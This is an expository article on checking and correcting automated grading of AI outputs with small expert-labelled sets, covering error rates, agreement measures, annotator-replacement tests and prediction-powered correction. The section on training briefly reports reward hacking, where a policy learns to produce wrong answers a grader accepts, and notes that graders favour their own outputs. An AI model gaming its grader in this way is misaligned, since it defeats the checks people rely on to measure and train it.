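# Anchoring automated graders to small sets of expert-labelled examples

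## Graders, trusted sets and the errors at stake

A grader is an automated check of whether an AI system's output is correct or good. Some graders are simple programs that compare the last line of a solution with an answer key or run code against a set of tests. Increasingly, the grader is itself a language model that reads the task and the output and returns a verdict. Developers add up these verdicts into scores for comparing models and also use them as rewards in training. Wrong verdicts harm both the comparisons and the training, and they usually go unnoticed until someone who knows the subject checks. The usual way to check is with a trusted set, a small collection of outputs labelled by experts or by another source that people accept as more reliable than the grader.

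Medical benchmarks can require more grading than physicians have time to do, which is one reason to use a model as the grader. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapts 79 health consultations from an existing benchmark to Japanese medical practice. Each consultation has a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. For a user with acute chest pain, one criterion gives nine points for telling the user to call 119, the Japanese emergency number. The grader receives the conversation, the answer and a single criterion, and returns "met" or "not met". Eighteen models answered every consultation three times, and the researchers graded the answers under both a translated and an adapted version of the rubrics, which took 110,808 verdicts. At one minute per verdict, a physician would need more than 1,800 hours. The project had planned for about 80 physician-hours in all, including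 the time for revising and reviewing the criteria and for labelling. The grader that the researchers chose returns roughly 7,300 verdicts an hour on one graphics processor.

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) attributes the spread of model graders to their flexibility and strong agreement with human judgements, as well as their low cost. It also reports that users often assume earlier studies have validated a grader, and apply it to a new task without checking it again.

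### What a trusted set contains

Each entry in a trusted set has four parts: the task, a model's output for it, the grader's verdict on that output, and the expert label, which is a qualified person's verdict. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) call this a "golden set" in *Balanced Accuracy*, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) call it a calibration dataset in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The expert label is the expensive part. Once it exists, anyone can run a new grader on the same outputs and record its verdicts for very little money.

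The Japanese project's set has 997 entries, drawn from 77 consultations. For each consultation, two physicians independently judged whether one existing answer met each criterion. A group centred on the physicians among the authors then settled the disagreements. The two physicians agreed on 75.6% of the 911 entries where both had read the same wording.

Expert labels can be wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that error rates measured against imperfect human labels therefore describe how well the grader agrees with the labeller, not how often it is right. Suppose a grader never errs, half the outputs are correct, and the experts mislabel one output in ten at random. The grader will then appear to be wrong on a tenth of the correct outputs and a tenth of the incorrect ones. The definitions below still treat the expert label as the truth, because error rates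 have to be calculated against some fixed reference.

### Two kinds of error

A grader can reject an output that is correct, or accept one that is incorrect. To keep the two apart, sort the entries of the trusted set into a two-by-two table. The counts here are invented, for a set of 200 outputs:

| | Expert label: correct | Expert label: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 90 | 30 |
| Grader rejects | 10 | 70 |
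| Total | 100 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly correct outputs that the grader accepts, here 90 out of 100, or 0.9. Specificity is the share of truly incorrect outputs that it rejects, here 70 out of 100, or 0.7. Both are calculated down a column, so neither depends on how many correct and incorrect outputs the set happens to contain. (With a rubric, "correct" means that the output really does meet the criterion in question.)

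Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0.6 for this grader. It also equals the acceptance rate for correct outputs minus the acceptance rate for incorrect ones, here 90% minus 30%. A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader that accepts everything has a J of 0, because its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 0. A grader that tosses a coin also has a J of 0. J is negative if the grader accepts incorrect outputs at a higher rate than correct ones.

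The rate of agreement between grader and expert is a poor measure of a grader because it depends heavily on the mix of outputs in the set. Collot and colleagues give an example in which two graders had to flag policy violations among 1,000 outputs, 83 of which were violations. The first grader caught 63 violations and wrongly flagged 133 harmless outputs. The second caught only 47 but wrongly flagged 69. The second grader agreed with the labels more often (90% against 85%), even though it missed more violations and had a lower Youden's J (0.49 against 0.61). A program that never flagged anything would have agreed with the labels on 917 outputs, more than either grader, with a J of zero.

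A small set gives only rough estimates of these values. With a hundred outputs in each column, chance alone leaves a measured sensitivity of 0.9 uncertain by about six percentage points either way, and a specificity of 0.7 by about nine. The invented table gives a J of 0.6, but the true value could easily be 0.5 or 0.7.

### From error rates to a reported score

The score that people usually publish is the share of outputs that the grader accepted. Two streams feed it. Let θ be the model's true pass rate, the share of its outputs that are correct; let q1 be the grader's sensitivity and q0 its specificity. Correct outputs make up a share θ of the total, and the grader accepts a fraction q1 of them, which contributes θ·q1. Incorrect outputs make up the remaining 1 − θ, and the grader lets through a fraction 1 − q0 of those. On average, then, the raw score is

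p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0).

If the grader from the table (q1 = 0.9, q0 = 0.7) scores two models that truly pass 40% and 50% of their tasks, both raw scores are too high and the gap between the models shrinks from ten points to six. The weaker model's raw score is 54%, with 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 from its correct outputs and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 from its incorrect ones. The stronger model's is 60%, with 0.45 from correct outputs and 0.15 from incorrect ones.

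Rearranging the formula shows where the lost points went:

p = (1 − q0) + (q1 + q0 − 1)·θ.

The coefficient of θ is Youden's J. Collot and colleagues point out that the published score multiplies every real difference between two models by J. With J = 0.6, a ten-point difference shrinks to six. The other term is the score a model would get if it failed every task, which is 30% with this grader. A model that passed every task would score only 90%.

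The raw score can therefore be too high or too low. Lee and colleagues use the same pair of error rates and find that the raw score is correct when the true pass rate is 75%. Below that rate the score is too high, because wrongly accepted outputs outnumber wrongly rejected ones, and above it the score is too low. A model that truly passes 90% of its tasks would score 84%. Progress on a benchmark can look slower than it is, because early models are overrated and later ones underrated.

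Grading more outputs narrows the error bars around 54% but leaves the true 40% outside them. When Lee and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 graded outputs per run, the usual 95% confidence interval around the raw score almost never contained the true pass rate, except at the few values where the two nearly coincide. Because the gap between scores shrinks, telling 54% from 60% also takes roughly 2.8 times as many graded outputs as telling 40% from 50% would with a perfect grader.

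The better model still scores higher in this example. As long as J is positive and the same q1 and q0 apply to both models, a grader with many errors will narrow the gap between them without reversing their order, apart from sampling error. The order can reverse when the grader's error rates depend on which model produced the output, which is called differential error. Suppose the grader passes a larger share of the weaker model's mistakes, perhaps because that model writes more confidently, and the grader's specificity on those outputs is 0.5 instead of 0.7. The weaker model then scores 0.36 + 0.30 = 66% and overtakes the stronger one at 60%. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that their argument for J assumes there is no differential error, and they cite evidence that model graders favour their own outputs and those of related models.

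### Three uses of a trusted set

People put trusted sets to three uses, and a set that serves well for one of them may be of little help for another.

The simplest use of a labelled set is to decide whether a grader is good enough. Hisada and colleagues ran nine grader configurations on their 997 entries and chose between them by a rule fixed beforehand. The rule used the agreement between two physicians as the baseline, and all nine configurations exceeded it. The rule selected a mid-sized open model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, which a laboratory could run on its own hardware. Several better-known commercial systems did worse. Few people would have guessed that without the labels. Choosing a grader this way requires the labels only once, before grading starts, and the chosen grader's scores still contain its errors.

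To correct a reported score, the analyst estimates q1 and q0 from the expert labels and solves the raw-score formula for θ. The published score then depends directly on the labels, so having few of them widens its error bars. The grader must also make mistakes at the same rates on the outputs it scores as it did on the labelled ones. This is a stronger requirement than being good enough, and nobody can confirm it from the old labels alone.

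The third use is in training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes automated checks as a replacement for costly human labelling. The model in training, known as the policy, writes several answers to the same task. The grader gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, and the training algorithm makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 with probability q1, and an incorrect one does so with probability 1 − q0. On average, a correct answer therefore earns q1 − (1 − q0) more than an incorrect one, which is Youden's J again.

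In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed how J affects a simplified model of training. When J is above zero, the policy improves, though more slowly at lower values. At zero, it drifts. Below zero, it gets steadily worse because the rewards favour wrong answers. Experiments on Python programming tasks showed the same turning point at zero, but the researchers used a small model and injected grading errors at rates they controlled.

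Real graders' mistakes tend to follow patterns, and a policy can learn to produce the wrong answers that the grader accepts, a problem known as reward hacking. The grader's error rates may also change simply because the policy now writes differently from the model whose outputs the experts labelled. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of such errors and found that almost every published rate comes from a fixed set of outputs. A trusted set that experts finished labelling before training began is poorly suited to monitoring a grader during the run, because it only shows how the grader treats the old outputs. Someone has to label some of the current outputs to find out how the grader treats them.

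### Four views of what the labels can support

Researchers hold four views on how far to rely on a trusted set. Some accept a grader's verdicts in place of the experts' once the grader matches the experts about as well as they match each other. Others say nobody should publish the grader's raw score, and use the expert labels to correct it. The correction can use the grader's error rates, as Lee and colleagues do, or prediction-powered inference, which takes the grader's average verdict on many outputs and adjusts it by the grader's average error on a few labelled ones. More sceptical researchers think a grader saves few labels, because measuring and removing its errors uses up much of the expert time it was supposed to save, especially when the grader is no more capable than the models it grades. Researchers who take the fourth view, which comes from the management of crowd workers, want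 continuous testing with gold questions, which are items with known answers mixed unannounced into the ordinary work.

The four views disagree partly about how much error is tolerable, but mostly about questions that evidence can settle. The quality of the experts' labels matters because physicians who agree with each other three times out of four set a low bar for a grader. Correction works only if the grader's error rates on the labelled outputs also hold for new ones, including outputs from models that did not exist when the experts did their labelling. Training can change those rates, and how fast they change determines how often experts must label again. Gold questions help only while they remain hard enough to catch a failing grader and stay out of the data used to train models and graders. All four views also assume that somebody is qualified to write the labels, and such people become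 harder to find as tasks approach the limit of what experts can check.

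## The view that agreement with experts licenses a grader

Experts who label the same outputs disagree with one another, yet developers usually accept a single expert's verdict. If a grader disagrees with the experts no more often than they disagree among themselves, replacing one expert with the grader should save a lot of time with little loss of quality. The argument is strongest for tasks that have no answer key, such as rating how helpful an answer is, because the experts' shared opinion is the only standard. It would be unreasonable to demand 100% agreement from a grader on these tasks, since no human would reach it either.

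*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) is an early statement of this view. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had six chatbots answer 80 two-part questions, then asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, which of two answers was better. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the same comparisons. They defined agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen raters give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. On the first part of the questions, with ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. Later medical benchmarks such as OpenAI's HealthBench make the same kind of comparison with physicians.

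Both pairs of figures support the claim that GPT-4 matched the labellers about as well as they matched each other. But leaving out ties removed more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and humans, presumably the closest ones. Agreement also rose from about 70% when the two chatbots were similar in quality to nearly 100% when one was far better, so a trusted set full of lopsided comparisons will make a grader look better than it is.

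Zheng and colleagues also showed labellers GPT-4's verdict when it differed from their own. The labellers called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. So the labellers were probably mistaken in some of these cases, although people can also abandon a correct answer after reading a fluent explanation.

### What each measure of agreement hides

Raw agreement is the share of outputs on which the grader and the experts give the same verdict. It depends heavily on the proportion of outputs that the experts pass. If they pass 90 of 100 outputs, a program that passes everything agrees with them 90% of the time.

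Cohen's kappa allows for agreement that would arise by chance. Let p_o be the observed agreement, and p_e the agreement expected if both raters handed out their usual proportions of passes and fails at random. Then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

The experts pass 90% of the outputs and the program passes 100%, so p_e is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The observed agreement is also 0.9, which makes kappa zero. Youden's J is zero too.

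Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for passes and one for fails. The F1 score for passes is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the grader's passes that the experts also passed) and recall (the share of the experts' passes that the grader also passed). The score for fails works the same way. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. It equals (J + 1)/2, so it ranks graders in the same order as J.

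The table shows these measures for the program and for the invented grader from the previous section, which has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7.

| | Passes everything; 90% of outputs good | Invented grader; 50% good | Invented grader; 90% good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 80% | 88% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Macro F1 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
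| Youden's J | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The program that passes everything has higher raw agreement with the experts than the working grader, 90% to 88%. The program scores poorly on kappa and macro F1, but the working grader's scores on both also fall when good outputs become more common, even though its error rates have not changed. The same grader may therefore have a kappa of 0.47 on one trusted set and 0.60 on another.

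Rank correlation applies to scores rather than pass-or-fail verdicts. Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients measure how closely the grader's ordering of the outputs matches the expert's, and both equal 1 when the two orderings are identical. Neither coefficient detects uniform leniency, because a grader that scores every output one point higher than the expert still has a perfect rank correlation. If the pass mark is 7, that grader passes every output the expert scored 6.

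Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for choosing between graders. Like J, it does not depend on the mix of outputs, and it stays the same if the "positive" and "negative" verdicts are swapped. They simulated 100,000 choices among three graders and checked how often the grader with the highest score on each measure was also the one that best ranked five models. This happened 75.2% of the time for balanced accuracy, 70.7% for macro F1, 67.5% for raw agreement and 61.7% for ordinary F1. The simulation drew the graders' error rates at random from the whole range, so about half the candidates were worse than a coin toss. The margins could well differ among graders that people would seriously consider using.

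Balanced accuracy is also incomplete, because it does not show which kind of error a grader makes. In an example from Collot and colleagues, 200 of 1,000 outputs have a fault. One grader finds 50 of them and raises 20 false alarms, while the other finds 40 and raises none. The first grader has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.61 to 0.60, and Collot and colleagues treat it as the right choice. A team that has to investigate every alarm by hand could sensibly choose the second.

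### The alternative annotator test

None of these measures comes with a pass mark. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, point out that no standard settles whether an F1 of 0.6, for instance, is good enough. They also assume that true labels are unavailable, whereas Collot and colleagues treat the labels in the trusted set as the truth. Their test therefore compares the grader with individual experts and checks which of them better represents the rest of the group. At least three experts label a random sample of items, usually 50 to 100, and the analyst then works through these steps:

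1. Set one expert aside. For each item, work out what share of the remaining experts gave the same label as the grader, and what share gave the same label as the absent expert. (For numerical ratings, use the distance between ratings instead.)
2. Find the percentage of items on which the grader did at least as well as the absent expert, and the percentage on which the expert did at least as well as the grader. Ties count towards both.
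3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the expert's percentage, because the grader is so much cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.
4. Run a one-sided paired t-test to see whether the grader's percentage is significantly higher than the expert's reduced one. If it is, the grader has beaten that expert.
5. Repeat this for every expert, with a correction for running several tests.
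6. Pass the grader if it has beaten at least half of the experts.

Suppose the analyst sets aside one of three physicians and checks whether that physician or the grader is closer to the other two. Out of 100 items, the grader is closer on 10, the physician is closer on 15, and 75 are ties. Ties count for both, so the grader scores 85% and the physician scores 90%. The physician leads by five points, but the allowance is 20 points, so the t statistic is −3 and the grader clearly wins. With the ten-point allowance for crowd workers, the same labels give a t statistic of −1, and the grader does not win.

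Whether a grader passes depends heavily on ε. In Calderon and colleagues' own data, nearly every grader passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and nearly every one failed when it was below 0.05. The suggested values are also highest where experts are most expensive, and in some of those fields, such as medicine, a wrong verdict can do serious harm. Calderon and colleagues accept any value that researchers can justify, and they list the consequences of mistakes among the things to consider.

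Six models, including GPT-4o, were tested on ten datasets. None passed on the MT-Bench data when the prompt contained no worked examples. This does not refute the 2023 result, because failing the test means that the labels did not show the grader to be good enough, and each expert had labelled only about 80 comparisons.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea for datasets in which different people label different items. The test draws three human labels for each item and replaces one with the grader's. It then compares agreement before and after the replacement, using Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for any number of raters. A grader passes if the replacement raises disagreement by no more than about a tenth, after allowing for sampling error.

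Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including several from 2026, on up to 20 datasets. The graders passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. With the best prompt for each combination, the figure rose to 47%, but this is slightly inflated because the researchers chose the best of up to five prompts on the same items. Every grader passed on a set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a set about loneliness, even though the human labellers agreed with each other very closely on that set (an alpha of 0.90).

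The best evidence that passing the test indicates accuracy comes from a set of photographs with known correct labels. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average human, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. But naming what is in a photograph is easy for people, who were right 94% of the time. On harder material, the experts and the grader may make the same mistakes, which Omar and colleagues acknowledge their test cannot detect.

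### How many items to label, and which ones

Agreement measured on 100 items is a rough estimate. If a grader agrees with the experts on 85 of them, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100), or 3.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 92%, and halving its width would take 400 items.

A hundred items are therefore too few to distinguish 85% agreement from 81%, the two headline figures in the MT-Bench paper. That paper had more data, with 859 comparisons for the first figure and 479 for the second, but the four-point gap is still uncertain by about four points either way, and by more if verdicts on the same question are correlated. The data support the claim that the grader agrees with experts about as well as humans do, but not that it does better.

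Both replacement tests need at least three people to label each item. In many cases they need roughly 100 items, or about 300 labels in all. The Japanese medical project described in the previous section had two physicians judge each criterion, which is too few for Omar and colleagues' test. Calderon and colleagues offer a variant for projects with only one expert, in which the grader competes with less qualified people to match that expert's labels. They admit that a developer could win this contest by recruiting poor competitors.

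Choosing carefully which items experts label can somewhat reduce the number of labels needed. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses other language models as stand-ins for the experts to choose the items. The stand-ins score every item, which costs little, and the analyst calculates how well the grader's scores correlate with theirs over the whole collection. The analyst then draws 20 random subsets of the size the budget allows and keeps the one whose correlation is closest to the overall value. Experts label only this subset, and the analyst uses their labels to estimate how well the grader's scores correlate with theirs.

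Across four datasets, including medical texts, this reduced the average estimation error by 18.7% compared with choosing items at random. It reached the same accuracy with 32.5% fewer labels. In one medical example, 25 labels were enough instead of 50, which saved about $1,000, assuming five minutes per label and $500 an hour.

A team that uses the method once should expect less. The method beat random selection in only 53.8% of individual trials, and at 50 labels the two were about even. It also assumes that a subset on which the models' correlations are typical will be typical for the experts too, which nobody can check beforehand. Unell and colleagues found that random selection did better on some datasets, and they attribute those cases to this assumption failing. The method is also most efficient at estimating a correlation, which can be high even for a grader that is far too lenient.

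### Errors that all go one way

The case for replacing an expert with a grader compares how often each errs, but not in which direction. Two graders could each agree with the experts on 940 of 1,000 outputs, 900 of which are good. If one rejects 30 good outputs and accepts 30 bad ones, it reports the correct pass rate of 90%. If the other accepts all the good outputs and 60 of the 100 bad ones, it reports 96%. When many experts share the work, part of their error cancels out because some are strict and others lenient. A single grader applies the same leniency to every output.

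In the MT-Bench paper, GPT-4 agreed closely with the labellers overall, but on mathematics questions it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. Zheng and colleagues reduced this to 3 in 20 by having GPT-4 solve each problem separately and then showing it that solution while it graded.

The alternative annotator test can also miss this fault. Suppose three experts agree on all 100 items and pass 90 of them. The program that passes everything ties with each expert on 90 items and loses on 10, so each expert leads by ten points. That lead is within the allowance of 20 points, and the t statistic is −3.3, so under the test's rules the program beats all three experts and passes the test.

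Something close to this happened in Calderon and colleagues' data. When people rated whether summaries were consistent with their source texts, they gave the top mark 89% of the time. Mistral, a small open model, passed the test on this aspect because it also gave most summaries the top mark. Across all aspects, its ratings correlated only weakly with the human ratings (0.12). Calderon and colleagues propose weighting the items to correct for this imbalance. Omar and colleagues' version of the test would fail the program that passes everything, because the test's margin shrinks to zero when the experts never disagree.

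Defenders of the agreement view can reply that the fault lies in reporting a single average, and that developers should publish error rates separately for good and bad outputs, and for each type of output. Chehbouni and colleagues include questions in their reporting checklist about such breakdowns and about whether the test set contains hard cases. Breakdowns do reveal problems. On Calderon and colleagues' skin-lesion images, every grader they tried passed on features of colour, but graders struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. On a set of conversations rated for safety, where people can reasonably differ, four graders passed Omar and colleagues' test against the whole pool of labellers, but three of the four failed against Latinx labellers alone.

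This reply is sound, but following it removes much of the saving that made the view attractive. If 10 of 100 outputs are bad, a measured specificity of 0.7 is uncertain by about 28 percentage points either way. Reducing that to nine points takes about 100 bad outputs, which means labelling around 1,000 outputs at random, and more for each type of output reported separately. Labelling only outputs that the grader rejected would find bad ones faster, but it would miss the bad outputs that the grader accepts. A developer who pays for enough labels will know the grader's sensitivity and specificity fairly well, and can use them to correct the published score.

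## The view that expert labels should correct the grader's estimate

A grader that accepts too many outputs can still produce an accurate score if someone measures the excess. If it accepts 54% of 5,000 outputs, and expert labels for a random sample of 200 show that this rate is 14 points too high, subtracting those points gives a corrected score of 40%.

This approach doesn't require anyone to decide that the grader is good enough. The corrected score comes with error bars, and with the right method a poor grader only fails to narrow them. Supporters object to publishing the raw score even when the grader agrees closely with the experts. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found that significance tests on raw grader scores give false positives too often. For many numerical measures of agreement, this risk was highest where agreement was "almost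 perfect", presumably because such scores contain so little noise that even a slight bias looks significant.

### Correcting with the grader's error rates

The older of the two main corrections runs the raw-score formula backwards. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues apply it to model graders. The raw score is p = (1 − q0) + J·θ, so

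θ = (p + q0 − 1) / J.

With a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and a raw score of 54%, the numerator is 0.24. Dividing that by a J of 0.6 gives the true pass rate of 40%.

The analyst has to estimate q1 and q0 from the expert labels, and dividing by J magnifies any error in those estimates. If the labelled sample gives a specificity of 0.75 when the true value is 0.7, the corrected score is 45%. For a weaker grader, with both rates at 0.6, the same five-point error changes the corrected score from 40% to 52%. The formula is undefined when J is zero.

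Let n be the number of graded outputs without labels, and let m1 and m0 be the numbers of labelled outputs that are correct and incorrect. In large samples the variance of the corrected score is

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1 ] / J².

Suppose the analyst has 5,000 graded outputs and 200 labels, 80 for correct outputs and 120 for incorrect ones. The three terms in the brackets are then 0.00005, 0.00063 and 0.00018. Dividing their sum by 0.36 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. The analyst would do better to ignore the grader and estimate the pass rate from the 200 labels alone, which gives a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 200), or 3.5 points.

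Lee and colleagues worked out when their correction beats using the same labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% when the true pass rate is 50%, the most favourable case, and about 93% when it is 90%. They tested several graders on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. In the version they presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, they reported that none was accurate enough yet, although the stronger graders came closer.

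Their confidence intervals include the uncertainty in the grader's error rates as well as in the raw score, whereas the usual interval includes only the uncertainty in the raw score. They also add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each error-rate count, so that ten right verdicts out of ten are not treated as proof that the grader is always right. In simulations with 1,000 graded outputs and 200 labels, the 95% interval contained the true pass rate about 95% of the time at all 21 pass rates they tried. On Chatbot Arena, with a tenth of the votes serving as labels, the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which reflects the real uncertainty but is too wide to separate models of similar strength.

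A better split of the labels between correct and incorrect outputs can narrow the interval. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind to get rough error rates, then choosing m0 and m1 so that

m0 / m1 ≈ (1/p − 1) · √[(1 − q0)/(1 − q1)].

For the 40% model, the ratio is about 1.5, or 119 incorrect outputs and 81 correct ones. This gives a standard error of 4.9 points, against 5.1 for an equal split. A random sample would have contained nearly the same mix, so the rule matters more for trusted sets that somebody deliberately balanced. The analyst also needs a way to find incorrect outputs without relying on the grader. Labelling extra outputs because the grader rejected them would distort the error rates that the labels are supposed to measure.

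### Subtracting the average error

Prediction-powered inference skips the error rates. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for sciences such as astronomy and proteomics, in which a machine-learning system can make predictions for a whole collection but researchers can measure only a few items properly. With m labelled outputs and n others that only the grader has seen, the estimate is

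corrected score = (acceptance rate on the n outputs) − (average error on the m labelled outputs).

The error on a single output is +1 if the grader wrongly accepts it, −1 if it wrongly rejects it, and 0 if the verdict matches the label. For the 40% model, 18% of outputs are wrongly accepted and 4% are wrongly rejected, so the average error is 0.14. On average, the first part of the formula equals p and the second equals p − θ, so subtracting the second from the first leaves θ. This holds for any q1 and q0, even if the grader is wrong more often than right.

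The estimate is unbiased only if the labelled outputs are a random sample of the collection that the grader scores. If experts label outputs that look interesting, or a batch from a different source, the grader's average error on them may differ from its average error on the whole collection. The analyst must also keep the labels out of the grader's development. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the predictions must be independent of the data used for the correction. If a developer rewrites the grader's prompt until it agrees with the 200 labels, the grader's error will be smaller on those 200 outputs than on the rest. If the experts are too lenient, the corrected score will be too high by the same amount.

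Because the two parts of the formula come from separate outputs, their variances add up:

p(1 − p)/n + (variance of the error)/m.

The grader's error is nonzero on 22% of outputs and averages 0.14, so its variance is 0.22 − 0.14², or 0.2004. The expert labels have a variance of 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. Subtracting the average error helps here because the errors vary a little less than the labels. With 5,000 graded outputs and 200 labels, the standard error is 3.2 points, compared with 3.5 points from the labels alone.

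The plain correction can also make the estimate less precise. If the grader labels outputs at random, with even odds, it errs on half of them, and the variance of the error rises to 0.49. The corrected score is still right on average, but its standard error is 5.0 points, compared with 3.5 from the expert labels alone.

### Choosing how much weight the grader gets

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, removed this risk, at least for large samples, by giving the grader an adjustable weight, λ. Their estimate starts from the expert labels and treats the grader as a check on whether the labelled sample was typical:

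corrected score = (experts' pass rate on the m labelled outputs) + λ × (acceptance rate on the n outputs − acceptance rate on the m labelled outputs).

Suppose the experts pass 45% of the 200 labelled outputs, and the grader accepts 57% of these 200 but only 54% of the other 5,000. The labelled sample was probably a little better than the rest, so 45% is probably too high. Setting λ to 1 subtracts the full three-point difference and gives 42%, which is equivalent to the plain correction. Setting λ to 0 ignores the grader and gives 45%. Any weight fixed in advance gives an unbiased estimate, because the difference between the grader's two acceptance rates is zero on average.

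The best weight depends on how much a verdict reveals about the label. For pass-or-fail verdicts it is

λ = [ θ(1 − θ)·J / (p(1 − p)) ] × n/(n + m).

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the part in square brackets is the share of accepted outputs that are correct minus the share of rejected outputs that are correct. For the 40% model, two-thirds of the accepted outputs are correct (0.36 out of 0.54), compared with about 9% of the rejected ones (0.04 out of 0.46). The difference is 0.58, which the second factor lowers to 0.56. In the example above, the analyst would therefore subtract 1.7 points and report 43.3%.

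The formula also shows why λ falls to zero as the grader becomes uninformative. If accepted and rejected outputs are correct equally often, J and λ are both zero, and the estimate uses only the expert labels. If accepted outputs are correct less often than rejected ones, J and λ are both negative, and the analyst can still learn from the verdicts by reversing them.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic tested the method on a count of spiral galaxies, using a classifier's predictions for about 1.4 million images. The classifier was so accurate that the plain and tuned versions gave nearly identical intervals, both much narrower than those from labels alone. In simulations with very noisy predictions, the tuned version did about as well as labels alone, while the plain version did worse.

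With the best weight, the variance is

[ θ(1 − θ)/m ] × [ 1 − ρ²·n/(n + m) ],

where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and labels. For the 40% model ρ² is 0.35, and the standard error is 2.8 points. Labels alone would need a sample of about 300 to do as well, so 300 is the effective sample size of the 200 labels and the grader together. The table compares the methods on this example.

| Method, with 200 labels and 5,000 graded outputs | Standard error | Effective sample size |
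|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 3.5 points | 200 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 4.9 points | 100 |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 3.2 points | 230 |
| PPI++ | 2.8 points | 300 |

Grading an unlimited number of outputs would raise the effective sample size only from 300 to 307, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the labels. A more accurate grader would help more, though sceptics argue that the gain cannot exceed a factor of about two when the grader is no more capable than the model it grades. Arawjo suggests using a grader if ρ² is at least 0.4 and calls it too poor to use below 0.2. With unlimited grading, 200 labels would be equivalent to about 330 if ρ² were 0.4 and 250 if it were 0.2. The grader in the example falls between the two thresholds.

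### How the corrections compare in practice

Chen and colleagues proved that the ranking of the three corrections in the table holds generally. In large samples, plain prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the grader is perfect, and PPI++ is more precise than either. For pass-or-fail verdicts, no well-behaved method can beat PPI++ without further assumptions, and fitting θ, q1 and q0 jointly by maximum likelihood only matches it. Joint fitting is more precise than Rogan–Gladen, although both use the same error rates, because Rogan–Gladen uses the labels only to measure the grader and ignores the direct evidence they provide about the pass rate.

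They also simulated collections of 2,000 outputs with 20, 100 or 200 labels on average and graders whose sensitivity and specificity ranged from 0.6 to 0.8. When sensitivity and specificity were equal, PPI++ typically gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than plain prediction-powered inference. When both were 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. With only 20 labels, the Rogan–Gladen estimate was also noticeably biased, because it divides by an estimate of J that may be close to zero.

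Chen and colleagues tested the methods on real data, using Chatbot Arena votes on Claude Opus 4 against three rivals, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. The graders were two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, and a random tenth of the votes served as labels. The graders predicted the votes poorly, with estimated values of J between 0.14 and 0.46. In three of the six combinations of grader and pair, the 90% interval around the raw score never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits. The corrected intervals all contained it about as often as they should, or more often. But the Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, so they ruled out almost nothing. Plain prediction-powered inference gave intervals 35 to 44 points wide, and PPI++ gave intervals 27 to 30 points wide.

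The comparison leaves out the simplest alternative, which is to use the expert labels alone. A tenth of the votes is 41 to 49 labels, and for a win rate near one half, the textbook 90% interval from that many labels is 24 to 26 percentage points wide. The graders seem to have added no precision in this test, though part of the gap between the textbook and PPI++ intervals may come from how they were calculated. PPI++ protected the analyst from bad graders, which is valuable, but using the labels alone would have done the same.

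*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) reports a more useful gain on a shopping-search benchmark, where it estimates the share of the first four search results that were relevant. People had labelled the results for 30 queries, and Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, graded the results for 60,000 more. Adding the model's grades reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about what 48 labelled queries would have achieved without the grader. The grading cost $946. Grading only 3,000 queries would have reduced the error nearly as much, at about a twentieth of the price.

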